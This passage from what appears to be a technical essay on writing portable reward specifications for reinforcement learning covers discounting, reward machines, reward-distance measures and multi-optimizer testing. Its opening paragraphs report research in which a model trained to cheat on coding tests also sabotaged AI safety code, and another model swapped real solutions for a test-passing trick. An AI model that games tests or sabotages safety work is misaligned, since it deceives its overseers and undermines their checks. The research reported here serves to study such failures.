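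The prompt can also change what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks it could pass that way. Once it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. In one, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

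Both runs used the same algorithm and reward function, so the difference came from the prompt. The researchers think the prompt works through associations in the starting model, which had learned from human text that cheating goes with other bad conduct. This is better evidence for Turner's second claim than the random rewards are, because the reward function had a definite effect on behavior in training, but what the model learned more broadly still depended on the prompt.

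### Whether longer and broader training restores the ranking

A defender of the ranking view can reply that these results come from narrow data or short training. If the cheese had been in a different place in each maze, a mouse that always went to the corner would have received less reward than one that looked for cheese. On this account, further training makes policies that merely resemble the rewarded one less likely and moves the system toward the reward's own ranking.

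The offline experiments support the claim about broad data. Wrong rewards did the least damage when the data came from one policy and more when the data came from many. On the HalfCheetah data, which contained runs with scores from about 0 to nearly 100, negating the rewards cut ATAC's score by more than half. The more varied the recorded behavior, the more the learner has to rely on the rewards to choose between policies.

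Shao and colleagues' runs give some support to the claim about longer training. Training with correct labels at first increased the model's use of code, as the other rewards did. The share of responses with code later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language, which did not happen with the random reward. Beigi and colleagues' coding model also moved toward its reward's ranking as training went on, and so abandoned real solutions for a trick that passed the tests.

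A policy-gradient method can reinforce only what the model produces, which probably explains why Mroueh's model hardly improved on prompts where it never succeeded at the start. More training steps may not help if the rewarded behavior is too rare to appear.

These findings also concern what systems do in training, which is weaker evidence than a finding about what they pursue. The two models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied both cheated on nearly every task, so their rewards in training were probably almost the same, but they behaved very differently elsewhere. Even with more training on the same coding tasks, the reward function could hardly distinguish them. The designer would have to add tasks on which the two models earn different rewards, which requires knowing in advance where their behavior differs.

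## What a portable reward specification would have to state

Many disagreements between optimizers start with an unstated detail, such as the discount factor, the meaning of a time limit or the range of behavior for which a proxy is accurate. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that nine of ten papers on autonomous driving left out details of the problem, which Knox and coworkers could learn only by correspondence.

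A portable specification would let engineers with different optimizers agree on which policies are correct. It would state the task metric, the discount factor, the rules for ending a run, the solution concept, and the permitted changes to the reward. It would also state the environments and degree of optimization for which someone has checked the reward, and what to do outside that range.

### The task metric, apart from the shaping

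Without a separate task metric, nobody can tell whether a bad policy comes from the reward function or from the optimizer. Booth and colleagues therefore advise defining the reward twice, once for the task and once for the learner, but few projects do. Eight of the ten driving papers used shaping. None of the eight described its shaping terms separately from the true reward, and three reported success as the total reward.

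Knox suggests plotting the return with and without shaping during training. If the return with shaping rises while the return without it falls, the shaping is leading the agent away from the task.

It also helps to choose rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the undiscounted return is minus the time taken. If it is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. If it is 1 for each step towards the goal, the sum is the number of such steps, which an agent can increase by repeatedly walking back and approaching again.

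### The discount factor and the end of a run

The specification needs to state the discount factor used to judge policies, though learners can train with a different one. For tasks that end, Knox recommends judging without discounting, because people don't discount outcomes exponentially and undiscounted sums are easier to interpret. Even a discount factor close to 1 can sharply reduce the weight of rewards that are only seconds or minutes away. If a driving program acts every 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward to 10% of its value after 23 seconds, and γ = 0.999 does so after about four minutes.

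Software can stop a run because the task is over or because time is up. If the task is over, the value of whatever follows is zero. If the software cut off a task that would have continued, the learner should add its discounted estimate of the last state's value.

Two papers on the hungry-thirsty task differ on this point. Booth and colleagues give the task a fixed length of 200 steps, while Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, treat it as an endless task that the software cuts off after 200 steps. In both versions, the best policy by the task metric is to drink when thirsty and otherwise eat, but the correct Q-values differ. If we ignore thirst, an agent that can eat at every step earns 1 each time, so with γ = 0.99 its last step is worth 1 in the fixed-length version and 100 in the endless one.

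### Tasks in formal languages

In a grid world where the state is only the agent's position, no reward function can express "always move in the same direction", but a reward machine can. A reward machine is an automaton that runs alongside the environment, changes its own state in response to events, and gives different rewards in different states. For this task, it would need a starting state and one state for each direction. The agent's first move would select the direction, and after that only steps in that direction would earn reward. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes reward machines as a common format into which software can translate task descriptions written in several formal languages.

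One such language is linear temporal logic, which describes whole runs using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its formulas have exact meanings that don't depend on any learner, which makes it appealing for a portable specification. But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that learners can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability and after a limited amount of experience, for only a small part of the language. That part consists of formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps.

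For example, suppose the task is "eventually reach the goal", and at each step the agent presses one of two buttons. One does nothing, and the other takes the agent to the goal with a probability of one in 100 million per press. Pressing the second button forever is certain to succeed. But a learner that tries each button a million times has only about a 1% chance of seeing the second one work, and for any number of trials, there is an environment where the probability is so low that the learner will probably never see it work. Discounting the reward removes this problem because choosing the wrong button then makes little difference. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, it lowers the expected discounted reward by about one millionth.

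The guarantee is possible for the task "reach the goal within 100 steps" but not for "never enter the lava". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) also proved that no algorithm can give such a guarantee for safety tasks of this type, and that some kinds of translation from temporal logic into rewards are impossible. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for a task to be learnable. Roughly, what happens after some point must make little difference to the score, and a computer must be able to work out where that point is. The condition covers reward machines and various tasks with time limits.

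A designer who wants to specify that something must never happen therefore has to add a deadline or a discount factor, which changes the task, or do without the guarantee. No single language covers everything, either. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reward machines, temporal logic and three other formalisms can each express a task that the other four cannot.

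### The solution concept and the permitted changes

The specification should state whether the goal is the best policy, the best policy for an agent that keeps exploring, or a softened policy. For a softmax agent, or a language model penalized for moving away from a reference policy, the specification also has to fix the reward scale together with the temperature or penalty weight.

These choices determine which changes to the reward are permitted. For exact maximizers in any environment, the only permitted changes are positive scaling and correct potential-based shaping. A specification for a narrower range of environments can also permit redistributing reward over next states if the transition probabilities are fixed and, as Knox notes, adding a constant if all possible runs from a given state have the same length.

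### Measuring the difference between two reward functions

An engineer who receives a rewritten reward function may want to check that it differs from the original only in permitted ways. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a measure for this purpose, called EPIC, that doesn't require any training. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

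C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step out of state s, with the action and next state drawn at random, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. This removes any potential-based shaping. The distance between two reward functions is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between their standard versions over some chosen distribution of steps. Correlation ignores scale, so D is 0 if the two functions differ only by shaping and positive scaling. It is about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite.

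For example, suppose an agent in state A or B can either stay or move to the other state, and γ = 0.9. The table gives three reward functions, with the standard version in brackets.

| Step | 1 for ending the step in B | The same, shaped with a potential of 10 for B | 1 for moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.275) |
| A to B | 1 (0.5) | 10 (0.5) | 1 (0.275) |
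| B to A | 0 (−0.5) | −10 (−0.5) | 0 (0.225) |
| B to B | 1 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) | 0 (−0.225) |

The distance between the shaped function and the original is 0, even though they look very different, and the best policy under both is to go to B and stay there. The last function differs from the original in only one number, but its correlation with the original after standardization is 0.10, which gives a distance of 0.67. The best policy under this function is to move back and forth forever.

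Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward function instead of the other. The limit is proportional to the distance, but it can be very loose. In this example the limit is more than 300, although the actual loss is 4.74 and no policy could lose more than 10. The distance would have to be below about 0.02 for the limit to fall below 10.

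EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. This suits a specification meant for many environments, but EPIC therefore treats two reward functions as different even when they differ only in how they distribute the same expected reward over next states. It also compares rewards on steps that can't occur in the environment, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may give inaccurate values for steps unlike its training data.

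*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances for a single known environment and discount factor. These also remove redistribution, so the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that a substantial loss is possible. EPIC guarantees neither under the paper's definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies. For one version of the measure, almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5 (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, 2024), so a distance of 0.4 is not much better than that of an unrelated function.

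### Checking a reward function against people's preferences

These distances need a correct reward function for comparison. Designers seldom have one, but they can usually say which of two outcomes is better.

Knox gives an example from driving. A reward function gives 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, which seems to be the right order. But a drive with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing ranks above staying parked, because its expected return is 4. With these numbers, driving beats parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. Published reward functions can be worse. Of the nine that Knox and coworkers checked, seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked.

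The trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues turns such checks into a score. It builds on *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (Knox and MacGlashan, 2024), which describes ways to find a mismatch but not to measure its size. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ, which Booth and colleagues used, and compares a person's ranking of outcomes with the reward function's. In the driving example, the four outcomes form six pairs. A person who would rather stay parked than risk the 10% chance of a crash agrees with the reward function on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the two outcomes in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

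Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task. The practitioners picked the one that led to better training 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. This was a favorable test, because the researchers had produced the expert's ranking from the task metric. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on these reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designers had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Designers with the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so the task remained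 laborious.

### The tested range, and what to do outside it

The expert's reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] works when the food is close to the water but not when it is far away. A specification would therefore have to list the layouts for which someone has checked the reward function. For a proxy reward, it would also have to state a limit on optimization, such as a maximum KL divergence from the starting model.

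The C standard places no requirements on what happens after undefined behavior. A reward specification could be more helpful by requiring the agent to stop, ask or be careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for working out when to be careful. In its example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, but the robot later comes across lava.

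The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the training environment. If r* is the reward function that Alice really wants, the probability that she writes r̃ is proportional to

exp(β · V)

where V is the expected return, measured by r*, of an agent that follows r̃ in the training environment, and β reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward function into a probability distribution over what she may have wanted. The training environment has no lava, so a reward of −10, 0 or 10 for lava would have led to the same behavior there. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and all three values remain as likely as they were before.

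The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the short route takes 6 steps and crosses one cell of lava, and the long route takes 10 steps. If Alice's function adds 0 for lava, a robot that takes it literally chooses the short route, which totals −6, over the long route, which totals −10. The cautious robot considers that lava may be worth −10, which would bring the short route's total to −16, so it takes the long route.

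In simulations, this approach reduced how often the robot entered lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It worked less well when a classifier had labeled each cell as a familiar terrain type. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer. Their method must solve many planning problems, which limits it to small environments.

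The specification would also have to state the reference point against which a cautious agent measures outcomes, because two cautious agents with the same reward function could otherwise behave differently. Measuring all outcomes relative to one of them doesn't change what an ordinary maximizer chooses, but it can change what a worst-case planner chooses. If the reference outcome always scores 0, the worst-case planner chooses it unless another outcome scores above 0 under every candidate reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results with the average behavior in the training environment, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

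### Testing with several optimizers

Compiler developers often test by running the same program through several compilers. If the results differ and the program has only one permitted result, at least one compiler has a bug. A team could test a reward specification similarly, by training policies on it with several optimizers and scoring each policy by both the written reward and the task metric.

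| Result | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Some policies have a much lower return | Those optimizers fell short | Train longer, change settings, or compare with an exact solution |
| Returns are similar but task scores differ | The reward function ignores something that matters | Add it to the reward function |
| The policy with the higher return has the lower task score | The reward function is wrong | Correct it before training further |
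| All policies agree on both | No fault found | Try other environments and stronger optimizers |

Both scores are necessary. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and two optimizers train on [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. One learns to stay at the water, for a return of about 100 over 200 steps and no fed steps. The other learns to go for food and is fed for about 45 steps, but its return is only about 80. By the task metric alone, the first optimizer looks broken, although it earned the higher return.

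Training can also miss errors that don't affect behavior in the test environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks C above B. Every good optimizer goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state. The team should therefore repeat the test in modified environments, including some that block the best outcome.

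Muslimani and colleagues did part of this. They trained Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa on every reward function, with 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, so that one lucky combination was less likely to decide the result. But they averaged the scores and did not investigate the disagreements. The three algorithms are also closely related, so a policy-gradient method would have added more variety.

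### A specification for the hungry-thirsty task

The table gives a full specification. The facts about the task come from Booth and colleagues, and entries with an asterisk are examples of choices a designer would have to make.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Environment | A 6 × 6 grid with fixed walls. Food and water are in different corners, which gives 12 layouts, with 5 to 16 steps between them. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step, and drinking at the water ends thirst. Eating works only at the food and only without thirst. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step. |
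| Start and observations | The agent starts in a random cell, hungry and thirsty.* It observes its position, hunger and thirst, but not the time left. |
| Task metric | The number of steps without hunger, out of 200, with equal weight for each layout.* |
| Reward function | 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. No shaping. |
| Discount factor and ending | No discounting for judging policies. Nothing after step 200 counts. Learners may discount, and may treat the limit as a cut-off.* |
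| Solution concept | The policy with the highest expected metric, without exploration.* A policy within 5% of the best in every layout passes.* The scale of the rewards has no meaning. |
| Permitted changes | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant, and potential-based shaping with a potential of zero after the last step. Learners may use other aids, but only the task metric counts in the final test.* |
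| Tested range | Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO, with 5,000 episodes each. No upper limit on optimization, because the reward matches the metric. |
| Outside the range | For a different grid or thirst rate, compute the best policy again before training.* An agent that meets an unknown object stops and reports it.* |

Adding a constant is safe here because every run lasts 200 steps. The same entry would be wrong for the corridor with a trapdoor, where runs can vary in length.

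Each layout has only 144 states (36 cells times four combinations of hunger and thirst), so a computer can find the best policy exactly. Booth and colleagues' validity test relies on this and computes the policies by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of every state.

The specification changes how we should read the comparison between DDQN and A2C. Both trained on the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. When the food is 16 steps from the water, staying at the water earns close to 0.2 per step, while going for food earns roughly 0.14. The function would fail the validity test in that layout, and an A2C agent that stayed at the water there would have been maximizing its reward. This can't explain all of A2C's low score, because the layout varied between agents. But a designer with this specification would have had to correct the reward function before comparing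 the algorithms.

### Cost, sparse rewards and shared flaws

One objection is that these tests take too much computation, since training five optimizers takes roughly five times as much as training one, before any repeats. Teams can reduce this by starting with EPIC and the alignment coefficient, which need no training. Muslimani and colleagues found that alignment coefficients from 12 ranked runs were highly correlated with those from 1,200. Solving a small version of the task exactly can also catch many errors. The objection is much harder to answer for large language models, because they have no exact solution and tests on small models can miss exploits that only larger ones find. Even so, recording which optimizer, starting model and training budget a team used takes almost no effort.

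Another objection is that a reward function that describes the task plainly is often sparse, which makes it hard to learn from. The bird, for example, ate 1 worm with the designer's own reward and 409 with a better one. A portable specification can still include aids to learning, as long as they are in a separate function that each team can replace. Formal task descriptions may make these aids easier to produce, since Camacho and colleagues use the structure of a reward machine to generate shaping automatically. But only the standard for judging policies carries over to a new optimizer, so a team may have to design new aids, with no guarantee of finding good ones.

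The most serious objection is that the optimizers may all share a flaw, in which case their results will agree and the test will detect nothing. Several small networks rewarded for average highway speed would probably all learn to merge, so the test would not reveal that stopping on the ramp scores higher. Gleave and colleagues suggest that reward models from different methods are more likely to be correct when they are close together, but this is also weak evidence if the models share training data. Teams can vary the strength of the optimizers as well as their type, include one that searches for high reward by any available means, and have people look at the highest-scoring behavior.

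These measures make a hidden flaw less likely but can't rule it out. Two compilers can agree because their developers misread the same sentence of the C standard, but anyone can check that reading against the text. A reward function has to be checked against the task metric instead. If both leave out the same thing, such as the political consequences of restrictions in an epidemic, a policy can pass every test under every optimizer and still be wrong.
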